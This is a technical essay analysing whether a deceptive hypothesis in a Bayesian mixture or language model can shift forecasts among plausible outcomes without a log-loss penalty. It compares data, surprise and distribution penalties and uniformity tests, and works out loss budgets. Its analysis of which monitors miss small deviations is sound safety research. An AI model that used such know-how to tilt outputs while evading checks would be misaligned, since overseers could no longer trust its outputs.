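# Whether hedged predictions let a deceptive policy act without a loss penalty

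## Log loss, Bayesian mixtures and the argument from counting deviations

Sequence prediction means estimating how probable each possible next item is, given the items so far. Large language models do this for text, one word or word fragment at a time. Some AI safety researchers hope to build very capable systems that only predict, because a forecaster with no stake in the outcome has no reason to steer it. A system that learns from data in effect weighs many rival explanations of that data. A concern is that one of these explanations might forecast well for a long time to keep its influence, then distort a forecast when people rely on it.

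The usual reassurance is that a deceptive hypothesis predicts the data less well than an honest rival whenever it distorts a forecast. The learner then shifts weight to the rival, and the deceptive hypothesis soon has no influence left. This is plausible when the honest forecast is nearly certain, but many honest forecasts are not. A text predictor, for example, may reasonably spread its probability over dozens of next words. Whether the argument still holds in these cases depends on what the loss penalty measures.

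### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

Suppose a forecaster has seen the first t − 1 symbols of a sequence and gives a probability to every value the next symbol could take. The *log loss* of the forecast, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that arrives. The loss is 0.01 nats for an outcome forecast at 99%, 0.69 for one at 50%, and 4.6 for one at 1%. It is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome a probability of zero. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so a forecaster's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence.

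If outcomes follow some distribution P, no forecast has a lower expected log loss than P itself. The expected log loss of forecasting P is called the *entropy* of P. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.056 nats. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, and with eight equally likely outcomes it is ln 8, or 2.08 nats.

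A forecast Q that differs from P has an expected loss greater than the entropy. The expected extra loss is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]. The order of the distributions matters because P generates the outcomes and Q is the forecast. If a coin is fair and the forecast gives heads 99%, the expected loss is 2.31 nats, made up of 0.69 nats of entropy and 1.61 of KL divergence. If the coin instead lands heads 99% of the time and the forecast is an even split, the KL divergence is only 0.64, so the overconfident forecast adds more loss than the overcautious one.

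*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) applies the same split to whole sequences, where a predictor's expected log loss is the entropy of the source plus the KL divergence from source to predictor. An honest forecaster's expected loss also includes the entropy, so a run of high losses in an uncertain situation is no sign of deception. Only the loss above the entropy can distinguish a deceptive forecaster from an honest one.

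### Mixtures and posterior odds

A *Bayesian mixture* is a predictor that averages the forecasts of many hypotheses, giving more weight to those that were more plausible at the start and have predicted better so far. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) likens it to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world and are not equally wise. Each member's forecast is weighted by the *posterior weight* of their theory, which is proportional to the theory's prior weight times the probability it gave to the data.

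For any two hypotheses A and B, this yields a simple rule:

posterior odds of A to B = prior odds × the running product, over all steps seen, of (A's probability for what happened ÷ B's probability for what happened).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the difference between the total log losses of A and B. If A has accumulated 3 nats more loss than B, the odds of A to B have fallen by a factor of e³, about 20. This holds exactly, whatever the true source of the data.

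Under this rule, confident hypotheses gain weight quickly while they are right and lose all of it on one confident error, as two hypotheses in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) illustrate. Under the first, a sequence of zeros and ones comes from a fair coin. Under the second, "always ones", the sequence contains only ones. If the two start at even odds and the first ten symbols are ones, the fair-coin hypothesis incurs a loss of 0.69 nats on each symbol and "always ones" incurs none, so the odds become 1,024 to 1 for "always ones". If the next symbol is a zero, the weight of "always ones" falls to exactly zero because it gave that symbol no probability.

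Training a neural network to minimize log loss can lead it to forecast like a committee of this kind, though it isn't literally one. Li and Teng, building on earlier work by Grau-Moya and colleagues, consider a model trained on sequences from many sources, each of which appears with a certain prior probability. The model with the lowest possible average log loss on such data makes exactly the same forecasts as the Bayesian mixture over those sources. It adapts within a single sequence as if it were updating posterior weights, although its parameters stay fixed.

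### How much a mixture can lose in total

The main guarantee for mixtures needs one assumption, *realizability*: the true source of the data is among the hypotheses considered and has a prior weight above zero. (A later section takes up what happens when this fails.) Under realizability, the KL divergence from the truth to the mixture, summed over every step and averaged over the sequences the truth could produce, is at most

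ln (1 / prior weight of the truth).

The result goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1978 work. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a one-line proof. The mixture is a weighted sum that includes the true distribution, so the probability it gives any sequence is at least the true distribution's prior weight times the probability the true distribution gives that sequence. Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives the bound.

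The bound does not grow with the length of the sequence. If the truth starts with a prior weight of one in a million, the mixture's total expected excess loss is at most 13.8 nats, even over an infinite sequence. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* notes that a finite sum of squared errors caps the expected number of steps with an error above any chosen size. With the same prior weight, the mixture's probability for some symbol is off by more than 0.1 on at most about 1,380 steps in expectation, and the true number may be far smaller. Hutter also shows that a closely related total (the sum of squared Hellinger distances, another measure of the gap between two forecasts) has a probability below 1% of exceeding the same bound by 10 or more.

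The bound does not restrict when the errors occur. Where the truth is nearly deterministic, giving 1% to the actual outcome three times adds up to 13.8 nats of loss, and the theorem allows those three occasions to come late and at the worst moments. In his own summary, Hutter describes the total bounds as strong and the bounds for any particular moment as weak.

Real training also falls short of the ideal, and Li and Teng calculate how much this can harm predictions. Suppose a trained predictor's average loss exceeds the minimum by a small amount η. Averaged over sources in their training proportions, the harm to its predictions is only of order η. For a single source with prior weight w, however, the extra error can be of order η/w, which is very large when w is tiny. Their construction picks an opening stretch of text to which the mixture assigns very low probability and replaces the forecasts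 that follow it with coin flips. If the opening has a probability of one in a million, an excess loss of 0.01 bits allows 10,000 ruined forecasts in a row. A predictor can thus be almost perfect on average and still be worthless in a rare context, with no deception involved. Any argument that applies the mixture's guarantee to a trained network has the same limitation.

### What a deceptive hypothesis is

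An *honest hypothesis* reports its best forecast and has no other aim. A *deceptive hypothesis* predicts well in order to keep its weight, but departs from its best forecast when that serves another aim. A *deviation* is a step at which the deceptive hypothesis reports different probabilities than the honest hypothesis would.

The idea that a mixture might contain such a hypothesis comes largely from a 2016 blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives a fuller version for Solomonoff's universal prior, which includes every computer program as a hypothesis and favours short ones. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of those universes. Beings who realised that their world was a hypothesis in somebody else's predictor would have a motive to forecast accurately at first, gaining influence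 over the predictor that they could use later.

One objection is that "predict correctly, then switch" must be a longer program than "predict correctly", so the prior already penalises it. Xu answers that nobody has to write the switch into the program, because the simulated beings reason their way to the strategy. The wider argument is still disputed. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* reports that its writer has never found the argument sensible. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to give it some credence but kept many reservations.

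The loss calculation depends on the pattern of forecasts, whatever produces it, so the argument does not require simulated civilisations. Much of the safety literature concerns a simpler case, in which a search through possible models finds one that pursues its own goals and predicts well because good predictions keep it in use.

### The deviation argument

The reassurance from the opening can now take the form of four premises, the last of which is meant to follow from the others:

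1. An honest hypothesis holds a non-negligible share of the mixture.
2. A deceptive hypothesis can do harm only by deviating from the honest forecast.
3. Each deviation costs the deceptive hypothesis log loss, relative to the honest one, on data that the mixture later sees.
4. So a deceptive hypothesis can deviate only by a limited amount before its weight is negligible.

An early statement of the core idea appears in a comment under the post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. The commenter considers a system that learns by watching a human teacher, and argues that a malicious hypothesis cannot always disagree with the correct one, because it is penalised whenever the system observes what the teacher does at a point where the two disagree. The commenter concedes that the attackers would presumably wait until late to disagree, so a long period of observation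 beforehand would not expose them.

Premise 1 is partly a claim about prior odds. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, one commenter saw a significant chance that deceptive hypotheses together have at least 2¹⁰⁰ times the prior weight of the truth. At a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, they could lose 69 nats more than the honest hypothesis before the odds were even. Cohen guessed the opposite, because a deceptive model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it, so the honest part alone should be simpler. The commenter replied that a part of a program is not always simpler to specify than the whole, since a short program may generate a long one and then run it. Neither side had a proof, and the size of the ratio is still a guess.

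Premise 2 seems true almost by definition. If the deceptive hypothesis gives exactly the honest probabilities at every step, the mixture's forecasts are the same as if that hypothesis were honest. The version in current safety work is stronger. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) restrict their argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. To cause such a harm, a predictor would need many coordinated departures from the honest posterior, or very large ones. The argument depends heavily on how many real dangers are of this kind, which is a separate question.

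**Premise 3** includes the condition that the data actually arrive. Weights change only when an outcome comes in and the mixture can compare it with the forecasts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies a system that learns to imitate a human demonstrator and acts only where the hypotheses with enough posterior weight agree. In the paper's formula for the posterior, the product of probabilities includes only the steps at which the demonstrator chose the action. When the imitator acts alone, nobody learns what the demonstrator would have done, so no hypothesis gains or loses weight from that choice.

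To illustrate Premise 4, suppose a deceptive and an honest hypothesis start at even odds, and the deceptive one counts as negligible once the odds against it reach 1,000 to 1. It can then change the mixture's probability for any outcome by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The deceptive hypothesis reaches those odds when its log loss exceeds the honest one's by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is its *loss budget*.

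Now suppose the honest hypothesis gives 99% to what in fact happens, and the deceptive one gives it 1%. At even odds the mixture forecasts 50%, so the deviation has a large effect. It also costs 4.6 nats, and the odds against the deceptive hypothesis jump to 99 to 1. If it tries the same thing again, the mixture forecasts 98%, barely below the honest figure. That second attempt takes the odds to about 9,800 to 1 and exhausts the budget. Smaller deviations last longer:

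| Deceptive forecast for an outcome the honest hypothesis puts at 99% | Extra log loss when that outcome occurs | Deviations that fit within 6.9 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 nats | 72 |
| 50% | 0.68 nats | 10 |
| 10% | 2.29 nats | 3 |
| 1% | 4.60 nats | 1 |

Even in its most favorable case, the argument does not rule out deviation. It allows one large lie or a few dozen small ones, so it is reassuring only if one large lie would not be enough for a deceptive policy's purposes.

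The budget is also less fixed than the table suggests. A deceptive hypothesis that copies the honest forecast between deviations doesn't recover the weight it lost by deviating. But if it forecasts better than the honest hypothesis for a while, it gains relative weight and can deviate more later. One participant in the *Formal Solution* discussion expected this, because a deceptive model could reason with a better prior than the mixture's own and find the truth sooner. Premise 1 therefore needs an honest hypothesis that forecasts about as well as the deceptive one and has a decent starting weight.

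Many deceptive hypotheses could take turns, each deviating once and then dropping out. Cohen points out in that discussion that if the truth has a prior weight of one in N, a predictor that follows only its single most probable hypothesis could make nearly N errors, one for each hypothesis ranked ahead of the truth. A full mixture does far better, because the total-loss bound covers all the deceptive hypotheses together. If N is a million, the single-hypothesis predictor could make up to a million errors, while the bound on the mixture's total loss is 13.8 nats.

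### Three reasons an honest forecast may hedge

In every row of the table, the honest forecast is 99%. A *hedged prediction* spreads probability over several outcomes, evenly in the extreme case. An honest predictor can have three different reasons for making one.

The first reason for hedging is chance. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss with better than 50% accuracy, however many earlier tosses they have watched. Even a hypothesis that describes the true source perfectly will hedge, because the source itself is random.

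A predictor can also assign the same probabilities out of ignorance. A driver at an unfamiliar junction with no signpost may think the station is equally likely to be to the left or to the right, though a look at a map would settle the matter. In a mixture, this kind of hedge comes from disagreement between hypotheses. If half the weight is on a hypothesis that is sure of "left" and half on one that is sure of "right", the mixture predicts an even split that neither hypothesis predicts, and one observation can end the hedge.

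The remaining source of hedging is hard computation. A shopper with a long till receipt whose total is torn off has enough information to work out whether the total in pence is odd or even, but until somebody adds up the prices, 50% is a fair forecast. Bengio and colleagues allow for this case in their scheme. The ideal posterior probability of a statement is a fixed function of the data, but a real predictor will often lack the computing power to find it, and the spread of its forecast partly reflects that shortfall. More computation can remove such a hedge, but more data of the same kind does not. Hard computation also makes realizability harder to satisfy, because the hypothesis that does the sum may require too much computation for the predictor to include it.

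The three cases look alike from the outside because each is an honest forecast of 50%. Premise 3 is obvious when the honest forecast is confident, since any shift large enough to matter takes probability away from the outcome that almost always follows. How much does a deviation increase the loss when the honest forecast is not confident?

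## Three ways to charge for a deviation, and which of them miss it

Whether hedged predictions let a deceptive policy act without a loss penalty depends on where the outcomes come from. People can treat a predictor's probabilities as a forecast and wait for the world to supply the outcome, or they can let the predictor choose the outcome by drawing an output from those probabilities, as a chatbot does when it writes its next word. Checks on forecasts and checks on outputs therefore measure different things. Steering among plausible outcomes carries no loss penalty under one common check, but it does under two others.

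To compare the three methods, suppose 16 next words are equally plausible at some point in a text, so the honest forecast p gives each word a probability of 1/16. A deceptive hypothesis would benefit if one particular word appeared. Its distribution q gives that word a probability of 1/2 and each of the other 15 words 1/30.

### What each penalty charges

A *data penalty* is the extra log loss a forecast incurs on outcomes from an outside source. If the outcomes follow p, its expected size is the KL divergence from p to q, KL(p‖q). The favoured word appears one time in 16. When it does, the deceptive hypothesis gains 2.08 nats on the honest one, because it gave that word eight times the probability. The other 15 times in 16, it loses 0.63 nats. On average it loses 0.46 nats per deviation, so the loss budget of 6.9 nats from the previous section allows about 15 deviations of this size. After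 four deviations, the deceptive hypothesis still has a 23% chance of being ahead by luck.

Language models learn from this kind of scoring. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse a learner that watches an expert and picks the *policy* (a rule for choosing outputs, which may be random) with the lowest total log loss on the expert's choices. They note that language modelling is based on the same method, with whoever wrote the training text as the "expert".

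A *surprise penalty* applies to outputs instead. A trusted model supplies the honest probabilities p, and each output x that the policy produces receives a penalty of −ln p(x), which is larger for less probable text. The expected penalty is the average of −ln p over draws from q. In the example it is 2.77 nats per word, exactly the same as for the honest policy.

A *distribution penalty* also applies to outputs but uses both full sets of probabilities. It equals KL(q‖p), which is 0.73 nats in the example. The order is reversed because q now generates the words. Developers often use such a penalty in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. In the usual form, given in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the penalty compares the current policy with a frozen copy of the starting model at each step and sums over the entire vocabulary, including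 words the policy did not write.

The two output penalties are easiest to compare one word at a time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) notes that the KL penalty can become part of the reward for each output. For a word x, the penalty is ln q(x) − ln p(x). This is 2.08 nats for the favoured word and −0.63 nats for every other word, which adds to the reward. The surprise penalty leaves out ln q(x), so it is the same whether the policy writes a word half the time or one time in 16.

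Other policies over the same 16 words bring out further differences, in nats per word:

| Policy | Data penalty | Surprise penalty | Distribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 1/16 for each word | 0 | 2.77 | 0 |
| One word half the time, the rest equally | 0.46 | 2.77 | 0.73 |
| Never one of the words, the other 15 equally | infinite | 2.77 | 0.06 |
| Never eight of the words, the other eight equally | infinite | 2.77 | 0.69 |
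| Always the same word | infinite | 2.77 | 2.77 |

The data penalty is infinite whenever q rules out a word that could arrive. The distribution penalty is small when q omits one of 16 equally good words, because such a policy behaves much like the honest one. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) notes that penalising the KL divergence from a uniform policy is the same, up to a constant, as rewarding entropy. With 16 equally likely words, the distribution penalty is ln 16 minus the entropy of q. It therefore depends on how concentrated the policy is, not on which words it favours, and cannot exceed ln 16, or about 2.77 nats.

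### Why average surprise is constant under a flat forecast

The middle column of the table follows from a short proof. If p gives each of K options a probability of 1/K, the surprise of every option is ln K. The average surprise over draws from q is the sum of q(x) ln K, which equals ln K for any q because the probabilities in q add up to one.

Splitting log loss into entropy and KL divergence also shows this. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) sets out the general version of this split. For log loss, average surprise is the entropy of q plus KL(q‖p). As a policy concentrates on fewer options under a flat forecast, its entropy falls by exactly as much as the divergence rises. In the example, the entropy falls from 2.77 to 2.05 nats and the divergence rises from zero to 0.73, with the 0.01 difference due to rounding.

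When the forecast is confident, deviating from it does change the surprise penalty. Suppose p gives one option a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The honest policy averages 0.33 nats of surprise, which is the entropy of p. A policy that always chooses the less likely option averages 2.30, about seven times as much, and a monitor would notice within a few outputs. But a policy that always chooses the more likely option averages only 0.11 nats, less than the honest one. Training a model to minimise surprise therefore pushes it away from the honest distribution and towards the most likely output.

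A monitor could avoid that problem by flagging averages that are too low as well as too high. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, examine such a check, the typicality test, which accepts a set of samples if their average surprise is close to the entropy of the distribution. They show that even a perfect model of the data is not enough to identify unusual data points. A reversible change of coordinates can turn almost any continuous distribution into a uniform one, where every point has the same surprise and the typicality test accepts any sample. Words keep their probabilities when they are renamed, so the argument about coordinates does not apply to them, but the test still fails if the distribution over words is uniform.

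A policy can deviate without changing its average surprise even when only part of the forecast is flat. Suppose p is one half, one quarter and one quarter. A policy that never uses the last option and gives its share to the second has the same average surprise as the honest policy, 1.04 nats. With only two options, at 90% and 10%, any deviation from the honest policy changes the average surprise. In a text, a policy can choose between two equally plausible words at a given point without affecting this measure.

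### Why log loss never exempts a flat region

The data penalty has no such gap because log loss is a *strictly proper scoring rule*. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting its real probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to 1950, when Brier looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

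Under log loss, if outcomes follow p, the average advantage of q over p is the sum of p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)]. Since ln r is at most r − 1, with equality only when r = 1, the advantage is at most the sum of q(x) − p(x) over the options that can occur. That sum cannot be positive, because the probabilities in p add up to one and those in q to no more than one. The advantage is zero only if q and p agree on every option, and negative otherwise. This holds whether p is flat or confident. In the 16-word example, q can raise the probability of one word only by taking probability from the other 15, and one of those 15 usually occurs.

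Foster and his co-authors turn this into a guarantee for a learner with limited data, which holds even when the expert chooses at random. Suppose the expert picks evenly among the 16 words, and the learner has a million candidate policies, including the expert's own. Their bound implies that after 140 observed choices, the learner has at most a 1% chance of settling on the deceptive policy. Like the bound for mixtures, this guarantee relies on realizability.

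Under strict propriety, a false forecast has a higher expected loss than an honest one, but honesty is the best choice only for a forecaster whose sole objective is a low score. A deceptive hypothesis may accept a loss of 0.46 nats if the favoured word is worth that much under its own objective. The argument also assumes that outcomes follow the honest forecast, so it does not cover a deceptive hypothesis that forecasts better than the honest one.

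Waghmare and Ziegel also cover forecasts that depend on context, as all text prediction does. The expected score is lowest only if the forecast matches the true distribution in every context, except for contexts whose total probability is zero. This requirement applies even where the honest forecast is flat, but it doesn't cover contexts that never occur in the data, where a predictor can forecast anything without changing its expected score.

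### What an observer can learn from outputs alone

An observer who sees only a policy's words can still look for patterns that average surprise misses. This is easy if the observer already suspects a particular q. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, interpret KL(q‖p) as the expected evidence from a policy's outputs that q rather than p produced them. At 0.73 nats per word, about ten words typically give odds of 1,000 to 1 against the honest policy.

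The observer usually does not know which word the policy favours. A fixed preference still affects long-run frequencies, and statisticians have worked out how many samples it takes to detect one. They often measure the size of the preference by *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.44 in the example.

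One simple test counts *collisions*, or pairs of identical outputs. An even choice among the options produces fewer collisions, on average, than any other policy. In the example, two words match with probability 1/16 under the honest policy and 4/15 under the deceptive one. Twenty words contain 190 pairs, so the observer should expect about 12 collisions from the honest policy and 51 from the deceptive one. The observer doesn't need a theory about which word to look for.

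In general, it takes about √K/ε² independent samples to distinguish an even choice among K options from every policy at a total variation distance of ε or more. For the example, the formula gives 21. *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* (Paninski, 2008) proved that no test can beat this by more than a constant factor, and gave a test that reaches the limit when options far outnumber samples. (Paninski's measure of distance is twice the total variation distance, which changes only the constant.) *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) showed that counting collisions reaches the limit however small the preference is. It also cites a result by Goldreich that extends the method to any known p, again changing only the constant, so the honest forecast does not have to be flat.

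When there are many options, the test needs far fewer samples than estimating all K probabilities, because the number it needs grows with √K rather than K. Gupta and Price (2022), in *Sharp Constants in Uniformity Testing via the Huber Statistic*, simulated a case with 10,000 options in which the policy makes half of them 25% more likely than they should be and the other half 25% less likely. The total variation distance ε is 0.125, so √K/ε² is 6,400. With 10,000 samples, each option appears about once on average, which is far too rarely to estimate its probability, but the collision test gave the wrong answer only 1.7% of the time.

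These results assume that the policy chooses repeatedly in the same context, independently each time. An observer who can ask a model the same question thousands of times comes close to meeting this assumption. Ordinary text rarely repeats a context, so an observer who has only a model's past writing must combine choices from different contexts.

Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, describes a method for combining continuous forecasts that would serve here, with a policy's outputs in place of the outcomes. For each output, the observer calculates the probability that the trusted forecast gave to that value or anything below it. If the outputs follow the forecasts, the resulting numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even if every forecast was different. The observer can then sort them into bins and test whether the counts are even. (For words, the observer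 also has to choose an ordering and place each word at random within its share of the interval.)

The number of bins limits what this method can detect. If there are too few, the values that a policy favours and those it avoids fall into the same bin and cancel out, but if there are too many, each bin holds too little data. In an example from Kipnis, the density of the numbers rises and falls 50 times between 0 and 1, by up to 20% above and below uniform. To keep the two error rates combined at 10% with 5,000 samples, the observer can use at most 303 bins.

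Combining contexts also works only if the policy's preference is roughly consistent across them. If the policy chooses its word in each context by a secret rule, the totals can be even although it never chose at random. A later section examines this possibility.

### Deviations that nobody scores

Of the three penalties, only the data penalty depends on Premise 3's condition that the outcomes arrive. If they arrive for one forecast in a hundred, chosen at random, the expected penalty for each deviation in the 16-word example falls to 0.0046 nats, and the budget of 6.9 nats allows about 1,500 deviations instead of 15. If the deceptive policy can tell which forecasts will be checked, it can deviate on the others without a data penalty.

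Much of what a deployed model writes has no true outcome to score it against. When a chatbot recommends one of several reasonable plans, nothing that happens later shows which plan an honest adviser would have named. A developer could ask a trusted person what they would have recommended and score the model against that, but this takes a person's time for every answer checked. The distribution penalty needs no outcomes, but it needs a trusted p for the context and access to the policy's actual probabilities.

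Some designs deliberately exclude scoring after deployment. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose learns from a fixed dataset, and its deployed answers never feed back into its training. They want this separation because feedback from consequences could give a predictor preferences about those consequences. But the separation also means that a deviation in deployment incurs no later loss penalty, so their case for safety has to rest on training being unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

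## Tilting the odds among plausible outcomes

When every forecast is scored against a real outcome, a false forecast always increases expected loss, however flat the honest forecast is, but the increase can be very small. A *tilt* shifts probability among outcomes that are already plausible under the honest hypothesis. How much a deceptive hypothesis can achieve by tilting depends on how many tilts fit within its loss budget and on what counts as influence.

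Influence is measurable in a system that draws each choice at random from its forecast of what an expert would do. The expert also records their own choice at every step, and the system learns from these records. Foster and colleagues discuss this kind of training as *online imitation learning*. If a deceptive hypothesis moves a probability δ from one option to another, then with probability δ the system's choice will differ from the one an honest system would have made with the same random numbers. Summing δ over all steps gives the expected number of altered choices.

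### What a small shift costs

Suppose the honest hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the expert's actual choice. A deceptive hypothesis that moves probability δ to other choices assigns the actual choice probability 1 − δ, so its extra loss is −ln(1 − δ). This is at least δ, because ln r never exceeds r − 1. Moving one percentage point (δ = 0.01) adds 0.01005 nats of loss.

Now suppose two options are equally likely, and the deceptive hypothesis gives them probabilities of 1/2 + δ and 1/2 − δ. Half the time the expert picks the favoured option, and the deceptive hypothesis gains ln(1 + 2δ) on the honest one. The other half of the time it loses −ln(1 − 2δ). With δ = 0.01, the gain is 0.0198 nats and the loss is 0.0202, so they almost cancel. The average cost is

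−½ ln(1 − 4δ²), or about 2δ².

Shifting an even choice by δ = 0.01 adds 0.0002 nats of loss, a fiftieth of what the same shift adds when the forecast is certain of the outcome. Halving the shift cuts the added loss to a quarter at an even choice, but only to half for a small shift against a certain forecast.

Most forecasts lie between these extremes. The table shows the loss penalty for moving one percentage point of probability from the likelier of two options to the other, and how many choices a deceptive hypothesis can alter this way before its total penalty reaches 6.9 nats.

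| Honest probability of the likelier option | Expected cost per step (nats) | Expected altered choices within 6.9 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01005 | 7 |
| 99% | 0.0031 | 22 |
| 90% | 0.00052 | 131 |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 345 |

Strictly, the loss penalty is linear in the tilt only when the honest forecast is certain. If the honest probabilities are p and 1 − p, a tilt δ much smaller than either adds about δ²/[2p(1 − p)] to the expected loss, which is again quadratic in δ. Tilting a 99% forecast therefore also adds little loss, provided the tilt is small compared with the remaining 1%.

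The loss penalty for tilting a forecast depends on how evenly the honest forecast divides between outcomes that serve the hidden aim and outcomes that do not. Having more options does not by itself reduce the penalty. With 16 equally likely words, moving one percentage point from one word to another raises expected loss by 0.0016 nats, eight times as much as at an even two-way choice, because each word has so little probability. But if eight of the words suit the deceptive hypothesis and eight don't, moving one point from the second group to the first, spread evenly within each group, raises expected loss by only 0.0002 nats.

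### How the total grows with the number of steps

When forecasts are certain, the loss budget limits how many choices the deceptive hypothesis can alter. Each shift of probability δ adds at least δ nats of loss, so with a budget of 6.9 nats the expected number of altered choices can't exceed about 7, whether the hypothesis makes a few large shifts or thousands of small ones.

At even choices there is no such ceiling. A tilt of 0.01 costs 0.0002 nats, so the budget covers 34,500 of them, which alter about 345 choices. Smaller tilts over more steps alter more. If the deceptive hypothesis has T even choices and a budget of B nats, the sum of 2δ² over all steps can be at most B. For a given sum of squares, the plain sum is greatest when all the tilts are equal, so the expected number of altered choices is at most

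√(T × B/2).

With B = 6.9, this allows the following:

| Number of even choices | Tilt at each | Expected altered choices | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 59 | 5.9% |
| 34,500 | 0.01 | 345 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 1,857 | 0.19% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00006 | 58,700 | 0.006% |

The total rises without limit as the steps multiply, but the share of choices affected falls towards zero.

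A deceptive hypothesis can stay within its loss budget even if the number of steps isn't known in advance. Suppose it tilts the first even choice by 1/3, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/5, and so on indefinitely. Its total expected loss converges to ½ ln 6, or 0.9 nats, well within its budget. But the tilts add up to 12.9 altered choices after a million steps and 19.8 after a billion, with no upper limit. This is possible because the loss depends roughly on the squares of the tilts, which have a finite sum even though the tilts themselves don't. Against certain forecasts, the same series of shifts would exhaust 6.9 nats in about 2,000 steps.

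These figures apply to a system that follows the deceptive hypothesis alone. In a Bayesian mixture, a hypothesis with posterior weight w that tilts by δ moves the mixture's forecast by only w × δ, and w shrinks as the hypothesis's losses build up. The mixture's total loss then limits the hypothesis's influence. For deterministic sources, Hutter proves that the probabilities the mixture gives to outcomes that don't occur add up to at most ln(1/prior weight of the true hypothesis), using the same inequality that makes the penalty linear. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the limit is looser when that prior weight is small because the true hypothesis contributes little to the mixture's forecasts at first. If the honest and deceptive hypotheses start at even odds, the limit is 0.69 altered choices rather than 7.

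For sources that involve chance, *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives a square-root limit on the total absolute error in a mixture's forecasts. This total counts a tilt between two options twice, once for the probability one option gains and once for the probability the other loses, so halving the limit gives √(T × B/2) again, where B is now the mixture's total loss. Over 34,500 steps, this allows at most 109 altered choices if the honest hypothesis starts at even odds, and at most 488 if it starts with a prior weight of one in a million.

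The same paper extends the contrast to decisions. Suppose the mixture's forecasts guide a million decisions, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the truth has a prior weight of one in a million. If the outcomes are deterministic and every outcome has an action with no penalty, the total penalty is at most 28. If a perfectly informed forecaster would still incur a total penalty of 500,000, the mixture can incur up to about 5,300 more. This extra penalty is only about 1% of the unavoidable penalty, but nearly 200 times the limit in the deterministic case.

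It is unclear how far the reduction by posterior weight applies to real systems. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano compared searching for a neural network to searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time. If that hypothesis is the deceptive one, its tilts reach the output at full strength until the learner replaces it.

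### The 2021 exchange on small stochastic shifts

That discussion also includes an early exchange on whether results for deterministic behaviour extend to behaviour that involves chance. It began with a sketch by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy of a predictor that queries a human when its hypotheses disagree too much. Each hypothesis is deterministic and predicts either 0 or 1. Kosoy assumes that the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most m and that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least h. She first discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below h. The predictor then outputs an answer if the surviving hypotheses that predict it outweigh those that predict the other answer by more than m, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other answer. Otherwise, it queries the human.

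Kosoy counts the requests in two stages. While the surviving hypotheses together weigh much more than m, the two sides have nearly equal weight at each request, so the human's answer eliminates about half the total. This can happen only about log(1/m) times. After that, each request eliminates at least one hypothesis, which adds about m/h requests. If m is 1% and h is 0.01%, the total is on the order of a hundred requests.

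The sketch eliminates a deterministic hypothesis after one wrong prediction. A hypothesis that forecasts 51% where the honest one forecasts 50% never makes an error of that kind, so it can't be eliminated this way. Christiano accepted Kosoy's argument for deterministic humans. For humans who choose partly at random, where deception could take the form of "small stochastic shifts", he expected the number of requests to grow as (m/h)², which is 10,000 in the example. He gave no derivation, but the quadratic penalty would suggest a square. If the learner has to detect tilts as small as h/m, or 0.01 here, each nat of evidence takes about 5,000 observations. At the ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ that Christiano feared, the scheme would be hopeless even if requests grew only in proportion to it.

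Cohen was less sure that the extension would be easy. He noted that a sequence of probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum. That can't happen when every probability must be 0 or 1, because such a sequence tends to zero only if it is 0 from some point on. He did not know whether this would cause trouble for Kosoy's scheme. The tilts of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on show that the worry is justified for log loss, since their total influence is infinite but they add less than one nat of loss in total. They do not refute Christiano's estimate, which concerns requests for help. A predictor could also still detect any tilt above a fixed size in a finite number of observations.

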